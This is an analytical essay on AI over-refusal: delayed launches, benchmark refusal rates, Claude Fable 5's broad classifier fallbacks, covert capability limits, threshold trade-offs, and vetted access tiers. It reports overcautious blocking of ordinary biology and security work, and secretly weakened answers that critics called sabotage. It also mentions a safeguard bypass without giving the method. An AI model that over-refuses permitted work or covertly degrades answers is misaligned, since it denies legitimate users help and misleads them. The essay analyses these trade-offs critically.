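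OpenAI's later reasons for delaying adult mode had little to do with misjudging adults. In March 2026 it postponed the feature again to concentrate on higher priorities. According to a spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again*, the company still believed in treating adults like adults, but "getting the experience right" would take longer. Later that month OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

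By then, the opposite error was drawing attention. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the system took roughly 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so that error rate could have given about 12 million of them access. OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had also unanimously opposed the feature.

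Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it first wanted to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. The report also mentions a technical obstacle, which was that OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual conversations and so found it difficult to train them to have any. Trained refusal hindered this launch as an engineering problem, not because anyone had set a limit on refusals.

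Commercial priorities also mattered. Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, connects the decision to OpenAI's turn towards business customers and away from what it called "side quests", and notes that investors had watched xAI face threats of legal action over sexual images made with Grok. Adult mode had no launch date in September 2026, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests. If OpenAI was right that adults should be able to make those requests, worries about harm and a change of strategy prolonged over-refusal.

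### Models that refused too much and stayed available

Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused many of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, and Meta's Llama 2 refused many of those in XSTest. Both models came out in 2023, and neither company withdrew its model because of the refusals. Meta had no practical way to recall Llama 2, because people had already downloaded copies. Anthropic promised fewer unnecessary refusals when it launched Claude 3 in March 2024, and Meta made a similar claim for Llama 3 a month later.

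The two companies in these cases may still have had a limit on refusals. Researchers published both benchmarks after the models came out, so the companies couldn't have seen those results before launch, and either model might have passed an easier internal test. But such a test would have been too loose to catch the problem users then met. OpenAI handled GPT-5.2 Instant similarly in 2025 and 2026, acknowledging needless refusals and fixing them in the next model.

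### How little an empty record proves

No public case shows a developer holding back a whole model because it refused too much. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because outsiders rarely hear about failed release candidates. A team whose candidate refuses too many harmless requests will usually retrain it or loosen a filter, then test it again. If the company hasn't announced a launch date, outsiders can't see the delay.

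Suppose that every developer secretly had a limit on refusals, that 5% of candidates failed it, and that 10% of those failures became public. Each candidate would then have a 0.5% chance of producing a visible case (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005). With 40 launches, and one candidate counted for each, the chance of seeing no case at all is:

0.995^40 ≈ 0.82, or 82%

If each of the 40 candidates independently has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. Outsiders would probably see no record of a failure, even though the limit had probably stopped at least one candidate.

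The result depends on the two assumed percentages. The last column below gives the probability an observer should assign to a hidden limit after seeing no cases, if they started at 50% and the only alternative was no limit.

| Candidates that fail | Failures that become public | Chance of no visible case in 40 launches | Probability of a hidden limit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 82% | 45% |
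| 20% | 10% | 45% | 31% |
| 5% | 50% | 36% | 27% |
| 20% | 50% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The absence of reported cases would almost rule out a refusal limit that candidate models often failed and journalists often heard about, but it is very weak evidence against one that candidates seldom failed, and only in private. On the first row's assumptions, about 600 launches would be needed for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. If only one developer had a limit, and that developer accounted for ten of the 40 launches, the chance of seeing no cases would rise to 95%.

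The low figures for publicity are more realistic than the high ones. Outsiders knew that Gemini 3.5 Pro and adult mode were late because the companies had announced release dates. They knew about the faults in Gemini's pictures and GPT-4o's flattery because they were already using both products. If a company sends a candidate model back for retraining before announcing it, outsiders see neither a missed date nor a faulty product.

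Developers also choose which delays to talk about. Zuckerberg brought up the Muse delay while arguing that each lab could set its own pace. A company that holds back a model as too dangerous can look responsible and make its model look powerful, but it gets no such benefit from admitting that the model wouldn't answer a pharmacist's questions. Safety is therefore probably overrepresented among the public reasons for stopped launches, and a delay with several causes may become known only for the most flattering one.

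OpenAI calls its safety evaluations "blocking", but it has never publicly identified a model that missed its launch because it failed one. These evaluations mostly cover harmful answers to malicious users. The lack of a public case involving over-refusal doesn't prove that over-refusal can't block a launch, since the same reasoning would imply that failing those safety evaluations can't block one either.

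## Claude Fable 5: a release with known over-refusal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 knowing that its classifiers would block many harmless requests. The company told users so on launch day and later explained why it hadn't waited. This is the best-documented example of a developer launching a model despite heavy over-refusal. Outsiders can learn more about how much over-refusal a developer will accept from such launches than from the lack of any recorded blocked launches.

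### The launch on 9 June

By June, Anthropic thought its safeguards were strong enough to offer everyone a model like the restricted Mythos Preview. It wrote in its launch post that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively "to release the model both safely and quickly". They would sometimes catch harmless requests, but on average they triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

The classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation (collecting one model's answers to train another). When a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the app notified the user. Anthropic argued that this was far better for users than an outright refusal.

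The biology classifier was the least precise. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer certain this was enough, partly because well-resourced groups might use a stronger model for dangerous research, and partly because models had become better at real scientific tasks. It didn't yet have a classifier precise enough to allow ordinary biology requests, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. It accepted "overly broad safeguards" in order to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could.

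Many of the resulting blocks were deliberate. Anthropic's post *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) explains the company's use of a safety margin. Cybersecurity requests range from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, with ambiguous requests in the middle. Anthropic sets its classifier to start blocking before the ambiguous range begins, so it also blocks requests that are probably harmless. These requests make up the margin. Blocking them catches some harmful requests that look more innocent than they are. It also means that someone who gets slightly past the classifier will usually reach only harmless material.

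For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users. The classifier was working as Anthropic intended when it over-refused, so a launch test that looked only for classifier mistakes would miss the over-refusal.

### What users and testers found

The day after the launch, a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus 4.8. The same question soon got a normal answer, but the journalist still thought the filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, publicly called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

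*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article published while the model was suspended, collects measurements of its over-refusal by professional model-testing organisations.

| Tester or test | Kind of task | Share that Fable 5 refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Ten tests of economically useful work | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
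| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These figures are consistent with Anthropic's 5%, which was an average over ordinary sessions, because benchmarks contain far more advanced science than most people's conversations do. The figures also show how unevenly the fallbacks were distributed. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index barely moved, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score dropped from 93.18% to 55.56%, which took the model from second place to 94th. Fable 5 must therefore have refused at least 37% of those questions. A limit on the overall index would have missed this problem, while a limit on GPQA Diamond would have caught it.

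Fallback also protected fewer users than readers of the launch post might assume. It was automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but API requests flagged by the classifiers got no answer unless the customer had turned fallback on. When fallback did work, Opus 4.8 sometimes took over in the middle of a task. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for tasks the safeguards diverted. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the switch may not explain the whole gap.

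### Why most fallbacks probably hit harmless users

Anthropic hasn't published the share of fallbacks that affected harmless users, but a rough calculation suggests that it was very high. In a million sessions, 50,000 (5%) would involve a fallback. If 1,000 of the million sessions were harmful and the classifiers caught 99% of those (both figures are invented), 990 of the fallback sessions would be harmful and the other 49,010, or about 98%, would be harmless.

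Harmful sessions caught = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

Harmless sessions with a fallback = 50,000 − 990 = 49,010

Share of fallbacks that hit harmless users = 49,010 / 50,000 ≈ 98%

The share is high because harmless users vastly outnumber harmful ones. It stays high over a wide range of assumptions.

| Harmful sessions per million (assumed) | Caught, at 99% | Harmless sessions with a fallback | Share of fallbacks that hit harmless users |
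|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 49,901 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 49,010 | 98.0% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 40,100 | 80.2% |

"Harmless" here includes people doing dual-use work that Anthropic meant to block, such as a security tester with permission to attack a client's network. Anthropic's 5% is also a share of sessions, not requests, so it isn't directly comparable with refusal rates from tests that count single prompts. If each session contained ten requests and each request had the same independent chance of triggering a classifier, a 5% session rate would mean only about 0.5% of requests triggered one.

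The 98% figure would make a poor launch limit. Suppose an update cuts the fallbacks to 20,000 and still catches the same 990 harmful sessions. The share of fallbacks that hit harmless users would fall only from 98% to 95%, but a harmless session's chance of a fallback would fall from 4.9% to 1.9%. The second measure reflects what users experience and doesn't depend on how many people attempt something harmful.

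If, with the same numbers, a classifier with a narrower margin produced 20,000 fallbacks but caught only 950 of the harmful sessions, the wider margin would stop 40 more. It would also add 29,960 harmless fallbacks, or about 750 for each additional harmful session stopped. That would be justified if one of the 40 sessions would have led to an attack on a hospital's network, but not if all 40 users could have got the same help from another model.

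### A separate complaint about secrecy

The loudest criticism in the first two days was about a separate policy of limiting Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them across many machines. Anthropic disclosed in the system card that it would do this by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model, without telling the user or switching to Opus 4.8. Its stated aim was to avoid speeding up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards.

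*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a backlash began within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

A weakened answer to a legitimate question is a form of over-refusal, but most critics cared more that users wouldn't know about it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, distinguished the two complaints in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He thought the visible filters for biology and cybersecurity could be frustrating, though Anthropic had the right to use them and did so consistently. But he couldn't trust a model that became less intelligent without notice.

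On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and agreed to send these requests visibly to Opus 4.8. Its spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Making the switch visible could have worsened over-refusal, because people trying to evade a classifier can see which wordings fail, and the developer may have to block more widely to compensate.

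Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits affected about 0.03% of traffic, while visible fallbacks affected up to 5% of sessions. The units differ, but the visible problem was much larger. Anthropic took two months to deliver its first big improvement in biology, partly because retraining a classifier is harder than adding a notice. Still, the reversal does not prove that complaints about over-refusal can force a quick change.

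### Suspension and return

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

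The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed their report and concluded that less capable models could produce the same results. It also argued that the method had unlocked only routine defensive work, which the classifiers blocked as a precaution, and no dangerous material.

To reassure the government, Anthropic's first public defence, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), cites users' complaints about overly broad safeguards as a sign of how strong the safeguards were. Anthropic added that recalling every model with one narrow gap in its safeguards would essentially halt all new frontier launches.

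The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic had worked on closely with the government. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish the size of the increase or say whether the government had made the classifier a condition of lifting the controls.

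Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days because of a reported failure to block something, and the fix increased over-refusal. No regulator intervened for the users whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked. The difference partly reflects the stakes, since a biology student could still ask Opus 4.8, while a successful cyberattack might be impossible to undo. But it also gives developers a reason to err on the side of blocking, because a company may lose its whole product overnight if a classifier is too loose and only gets complaints if it is too strict.

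Anthropic's proposed remedy might reduce that pressure. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of techniques that bypass safeguards. The scale has four criteria:

- how much the technique adds to what a user could already do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could discover it

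None of the four covers how many harmless requests a fix would block. A shared scale could still help harmless users, because a developer that can show a gap is minor has less need to close it with an overly broad classifier.

### The August biology update

Anthropic released a narrower biology classifier on 7 August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. To build the classifier, the company rewrote the rules used to teach it what to block, describing harmless uses in detail and asking internal and external experts for comments. It then produced new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that harmful and dual-use research would still generally trigger it.

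People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret a lab result, explain symptoms or help with a biology course, usually without a downgrade. Health professionals could use it for more clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, which by then was the newer Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

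The size of the drop suggests how broad the first classifier was. If the mix of requests stayed the same, and if Anthropic was right to let the additional requests through, about 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch were unnecessary. Outsiders can't check either condition. Anthropic wrote that it had intentionally launched with "almost all biology queries blocked".

In the same post, Anthropic said that holding Fable 5 back until the safeguards were much better would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". The new classifier arrived 59 days after the launch, so the estimate is plausible. Fable 5 was suspended for part of that time, so by not waiting, Anthropic gave the public about 40 extra days with the model for everything except biology and security work.

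The wait might also have been longer than 59 days. Anthropic required customers to let it keep Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly so that it could find and reduce false positives. Without a launch, it would not have had this traffic to learn from, though a limited trial with a few thousand biologists could have provided some of the same information.

### How later releases set the margin

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, was better at cyberattacks than Fable 5, so Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" for cybersecurity. Anthropic still expected significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had produced at launch.

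The two claims are compatible for two reasons. First, Anthropic had changed what it wanted to block. It now let everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders, but still blocked searches of compiled programs, which attackers more often need. Second, the system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Anthropic intends to block the requests in the safety margin, so they don't count as false positives, however wide the margin becomes. In its June and August posts, the company had called those same blocks false positives. If a rule limited a developer's false-positive rate, the developer could comply by reclassifying its errors as margin, so the rule would need to cover blocks in the margin too.

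The comparisons behind Anthropic's published improvements also differ.

| Update | Reported change | Compared with | Where Anthropic measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology classifier, August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Fable 5 at launch | Across its products |
| Fable 5.1, September | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session | Fable 5's previous safeguards | Claude Code |
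| Fable 5.2, November | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks | Fable 5.1 | claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork |

If these percentages could be combined, Fable 5.2 would block about 16% as many cybersecurity requests as Fable 5 did before September (0.4 × 0.4), and about 9% as many biology requests as Fable 5 did at launch (0.15 × 0.6). The true figures could differ a lot, because people use the products for different work. The September baseline was also probably July's stricter classifier, in which case part of September's 60% reduction only reversed the increase in blocking that came with Fable 5's return.

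Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the 60% reduction both as fewer false positives and as fewer interventions. An intervention may be correct, and some stopped because Anthropic began allowing the work. The figure is therefore good evidence that programmers were interrupted less often, but weaker evidence that the classifier became more accurate. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic claimed that Fable 5.2's safeguards were as robust as before.

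Customers gave Anthropic a commercial reason to keep loosening the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of the interventions. The safeguards also lowered Anthropic's advertised results. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate a computer, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened.

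Even so, Fable 5.1's safeguards still triggered more often than those of Opus 5, a model with weaker cyber abilities. Anthropic seems to set a wider margin for models it considers more dangerous, then narrow it as its classifiers improve. As in its system cards, it named no maximum rate for the next version.

### An accepted price or a restricted launch

Anthropic's own explanations suggest that it accepted over-refusal as a tradeoff. It knew about the problem, considered waiting and launched anyway. If it had capped fallbacks on harmless biology questions at even 50%, Fable 5 would have exceeded the cap, and Anthropic would have had to waive it or hold the model until a better classifier was ready. An overall cap is harder to rule out, since Fable 5 would have met a limit of 5% of sessions. But Anthropic has never mentioned one, and such a cap would do little for biologists if nearly every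 biology question could still trigger a fallback.

The June release can also be seen as a restricted launch. Anthropic in effect kept the public on Opus 4.8 for biology and offensive security and released Fable 5 for everything else. Biologists would have been using Opus 4.8 during a delay anyway, so the fallback was usually little worse for them than waiting, while programmers and lawyers got a better model sooner. Anthropic also considered the drawbacks of refusals when it chose fallback over refusal in its apps, measured how often fallbacks occurred and planned special access for biomedical researchers.

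This second view is persuasive for people using Anthropic's apps, but less so for API customers, who got a refusal by default, and for anyone whose long task changed models halfway through. It also depends on comparing the launch with a delay. Biologists lost a great deal compared with what Fable 5 could have done for them behind a more precise classifier.

Both views place over-refusal at level 4 of five, meaning it is weighed at sign-off but is not a blocking criterion. Anthropic's system cards alone support only a lower level, but the company also described a trade-off that it had considered and decided. In November Anthropic again said strong safeguards were the reason it could offer Fable to all users, but it set no limit on how many harmless requests those safeguards could block.

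How far this applies elsewhere depends on where the refusals come from. Fable 5's came overwhelmingly from separate classifiers, since the model itself refused almost none of the benign prompts in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic could therefore retrain a classifier while the model stayed on sale, and it had a capable older model to fall back on. A developer whose model was itself trained to refuse too much would have to retrain and retest the model, and might be less willing to launch before fixing the problem. Fable 5 was also unusually dangerous without its safeguards. A developer whose model had no special skill in biology couldn't cite the risk of a biological weapon to justify releasing it if it refused nearly every question about proteins.

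## Refusal limits on safety filters

Anthropic launched Fable 5 despite its classifiers' refusals, but the company's researchers had earlier described another classifier's refusal rate as too high for practical use. A developer may therefore limit over-refusal in its filters even without setting such a limit for its models.

### How a threshold works

A safety classifier scores each request or reply, for example from 0 to 1, with higher scores for text that looks more harmful. The developer picks a threshold, and the service blocks anything that scores above it. Suppose a pharmacist's question about lethal drug combinations scores 0.6, a blunt request for help with a poisoning scores 0.9, and a carefully worded version of the same request scores 0.55. A threshold of 0.8 blocks only the blunt request. A threshold of 0.5 blocks both harmful requests, but also the pharmacist's question. No threshold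 can block both harmful requests and allow the pharmacist's question, because the question scores higher than the carefully worded request.

Moving the threshold therefore trades missed harm against false positives. To reduce both, the developer needs a classifier that separates the scores of harmful and harmless requests more clearly.

The table shows an invented classifier at three settings. The last two columns assume a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful.

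| Setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 0.3% | 100 | 2,997 |
| Medium | 97% | 1% | 30 | 9,990 |
| Strict | 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 |

Two developers with the same classifier and the same test results can choose different settings, depending on which error rate they fix in advance. A developer that caps false positives at 1% will rule out the strict setting for over-refusal and choose the medium setting, which catches the most harm under the cap. If a developer instead insists on catching 99% of harmful requests, only the strict setting misses little enough harm, and the developer has to accept five times as many false positives.

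The strict setting also blocks far more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. Moving from loose to medium stops 70 more harmful requests and blocks about 100 extra harmless ones for each. Moving from medium to strict stops only 20 more and blocks about 2,000 extra harmless ones for each.

If a developer adopted both rules, none of the settings would pass, and the developer would have to build a better classifier. A refusal limit on a filter could therefore delay a model that is too dangerous to launch without a classifier.

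### Anthropic's weapons classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model writes training examples from a list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a "constitution". This list is separate from the constitution that Anthropic uses to shape Claude's values.

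An early prototype of Anthropic's safety filter refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The team had designed it to be as hard to defeat as possible, and listed its "impractically high refusal rates" as a limitation. They considered a low false-positive rate, along with reasonable cost and speed, necessary for any safeguard that a company could deploy. The prototype was an experiment that Anthropic may never have considered releasing, so it isn't a clear case of refusals blocking a launch.

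The researchers then described more kinds of harmless content in the constitution, varied the training examples and reset the thresholds. An improved classifier refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic, a rate they called acceptable. Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly range from 0.2 to 0.55 points.

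For the chemical-weapons version, the team tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most harmful requests within three limits:

- at most 0.5 points of added false positives on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations
- at most 5% false positives on single questions from WildChat
- at most 5 points of added false positives on OR-Bench, the set of harmless prompts that look dangerous

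This is the same kind of rule as the 1% cap in the invented example. Any combination that exceeded a limit was rejected, however much harm it caught. Over-refusal therefore worked much like a blocking criterion for classifier settings. But the limits applied to test sets, not to Claude's own traffic, and Sharma and colleagues don't explain who could have waived them or whether they were set before the first results.

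In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote that the earlier system's 0.38% refusal rate and extra computation had limited its viability. In 2025, Anthropic's team had presented the same refusal rate as evidence that the system was viable. Anthropic's standard for refusals on real traffic was evidently a judgement that changed as the technology improved.

For most comparisons, the newer research also set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, then measured how well it stopped harmful requests. In the final two-stage system, a probe that needs little computation monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The system then uses both scores to decide whether to block. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, ending on 1 January 2026, the probe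 passed on about 5.5% of traffic for a second check, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for blocking. The developer can set the probe to flag exchanges readily because its false alarms mostly lead to extra computation instead of refusals.

| System | Refusals on real traffic | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 0.0187 | 100 |
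| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 0.038% | 0.0089 | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 0.0088 | 27.8 |
| Final system, with a probe | 0.050% | 0.0051 | 3.5 |

Refusals and weaknesses both fell between the previous generation and the final system, which changing the threshold alone could not have achieved. The size of the improvement in robustness is uncertain because testers found only one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate systems, but it took far less compute to run and was apparently harder to defeat. Once refusals were low enough, the researchers prioritized other goals, as a developer with a cap on refusals would.

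Cunningham and colleagues conclude that their systems meet "the stringent false positive and computational constraints required for deployment". This is the strongest published sign that Anthropic won't deploy a filter that refuses too much, though they don't give the maximum refusal rate allowed. Understanding AI reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had rolled out the upgraded system earlier that year.

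Although the overall rates are low, over-refusal may be more common on scientific questions. The 2025 classifiers added noticeably more false positives on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and the 2026 probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers it was compared with.

### OpenAI's filters

OpenAI has published no equivalent cap. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on its new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards could get in the way of harmless users, and let them retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

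OpenAI reports that on deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases it should have caught. It gives no false-positive rate alongside these figures, so they don't show how often the system flagged harmless content. The figures also suggest that OpenAI did not enforce a strict limit on missed harm, because any minimum catch rate it set for cybersecurity on this test was either no higher than 80.6% or waived.

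Before the general release, OpenAI looked at how its safeguards affected harmless use. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi quotes the company as wanting its limited preview to show "whether legitimate users can still complete normal work reliably and efficiently". Bad enough results might have delayed the release, but OpenAI stated no pass mark and released the model with safeguards it expected to cause friction. This fits level 4 of the five (weighed at sign-off).

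Biology tests allow a more direct comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and its more dangerous successor, GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio, which worked with xAI on its biology and chemistry test, tested both models with their safeguards on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports these results and those of OpenAI's own test of the models without filters.

| Biology test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
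| SecureBio: requests it wanted refused that got an answer | 33.8% | 17.1% |
| SecureBio: harmless requests refused | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| OpenAI, without filters: harmless requests refused | 1.1% | 2.2% |

Under a 1% cap on SecureBio's test, Sol would have just passed and Astra would have failed. OpenAI launched Astra and said its own test showed slightly worse over-refusal and substantially better safety. SecureBio counts a reply with no real substance as a refusal, so some of Astra's 4.7% may be safe completions that gave only general guidance. The rise is still large, and it came without a higher danger rating in biology, where OpenAI was only beginning to prepare for a model at the Critical level.

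On OpenAI's test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused 15.2% of harmless biology requests, and its successor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, refused 30.4%. These figures come from later versions of the models, but if the launch versions were similar, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking even though its over-refusal rate in biology was twice its predecessor's. The rate then fell to 8.3% with GPT-5.5 and 1.1% with Sol, which suggests that OpenAI trained the models to reduce over-refusal in biology.

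### Looser limits for vetted users

OpenAI's main answer to over-refusal in cybersecurity has been to vary limits by user. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many security professionals faced high refusal rates across frontier models. OpenAI responded by expanding Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders, which now has two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* acknowledges that the company's filters "can also block legitimate defensive work". Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's general models without those filters. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained to refuse fewer high-risk requests.

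The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber three days after delaying Astra over its hacking ability. The two decisions are consistent if the deciding factor is who uses the model. If a vetted group makes only 10 harmful requests per million, the hypothetical classifier's loose setting, which misses 10% of harmful requests, would miss one per million, compared with 100 among the general public. A developer can therefore reduce refusals for vetted users while letting through very few additional harmful requests.

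If OpenAI considers an account high-risk, it instead has Astra refuse most of the dual-use security work that the model would normally do.

The public version of Astra can review code for flaws and fix them, but it refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). These exploits are working demonstrations that an attacker could use a flaw, and defenders write them to find out which flaws are urgent. OpenAI measured how many such tasks each model completed with and without Daybreak Blue.

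| Task | Sol, standard access | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Safeguards, not a lack of ability, cause nearly all of Astra's failures on exploit tasks with standard access. Those failures are over-refusals for a security team testing its own software, but OpenAI intends them to restrict everyone it hasn't vetted. The restriction predates the Critical rating, since Sol, which OpenAI had rated one level lower, completed only 5% of the same tasks.

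The rating had more effect on who could get the looser version. At launch, OpenAI limited Astra's advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue later. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity and request access. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the tasks in a separate test of advanced hacking requests. OpenAI runs a similar programme for biology, open only to organisations.

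Vetted access doesn't help students or hobbyists who don't qualify. It may also weaken the pressure to improve the public filter, because the professionals with the strongest complaints can avoid it.

### What happened to the limit as models became more dangerous

Anthropic mentioned no cap on false positives for Fable 5's classifier system as a whole, though it may have kept a strict cap on the narrow weapons classifier within it. With Fable 5's wider safety margin, classifiers triggered in up to 5% of sessions, compared with 0.05% of queries in the trial on Sonnet 4.5. These rates are not directly comparable because the units differ and Fable 5's classifiers covered far more subjects.

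OpenAI has not published a cap on refusals that Astra could have exceeded. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI warned that its safeguards would cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and could interrupt even work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, especially when an agent ran for a long time. The company evidently had a lower level of friction in mind and launched without reaching it, so that level was a target rather than a requirement for launch. OpenAI promised to keep adjusting the safeguards after launch.

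Both companies acted as though they were weighing needless blocks against missed harmful requests. In the invented example, the strict setting blocks about 2,000 extra harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. A developer would accept that trade only if it thought a successful harmful request did more damage than about 2,000 needless blocks. As models become better at hacking or biology, a missed request does more damage, so a developer that weighs the two errors will tolerate more over-refusal. Under a fixed cap on over-refusal, it would have to improve the classifier, let more harm through or hold back the model.

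## Whether over-refusal should block a launch, and how to write the rule

A fixed cap on over-refusal would sometimes force a developer to hold back a model that most people could use without trouble. People who think only harm should stop a launch argue mainly that harmful output can do larger and more lasting damage than a refusal, that developers can fix refusals after launch, that users can turn to another model in the meantime, and that a delayed model helps nobody. These arguments justify a looser limit on refusals than on harm, but they don't justify having no limit.

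### Harm that nobody can undo

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new and "instantaneous or irremediable". A student who gets no answer about viruses can ask again later, whereas an engineered virus can't be recalled once it is released. Anthropic relied on the same contrast when it launched Fable 5 with most biology blocked.

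This is the best argument for treating the two errors unequally, but it applies only to catastrophic harm. Most harmful-output tests also cover things like illegal drugs and petty fraud, and developers have launched models that got worse on some of these.

A larger harm deserves a larger weight, but not an unlimited one. Even a weight that allows many needless refusals sets a limit on them. For example, a developer that thinks one successful harmful request does as much damage as 10,000 needless refusals should reject a filter setting that blocks 50,000 harmless requests to stop one more harmful one.

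Refusals can do permanent damage too. Anthropic points out that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. A filter that blocks such work might delay a treatment that some patients can't wait for. A launch committee may well give these patients too little weight, because nobody could name them, whereas the victims of an attack would be in the news.

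### Fixes that come later

A developer can loosen a classifier in an afternoon, but better fixes take longer. Anthropic's first large improvement to Fable 5's biology classifier took 59 days, and OpenAI took about three months to replace GPT-5.2 Instant.

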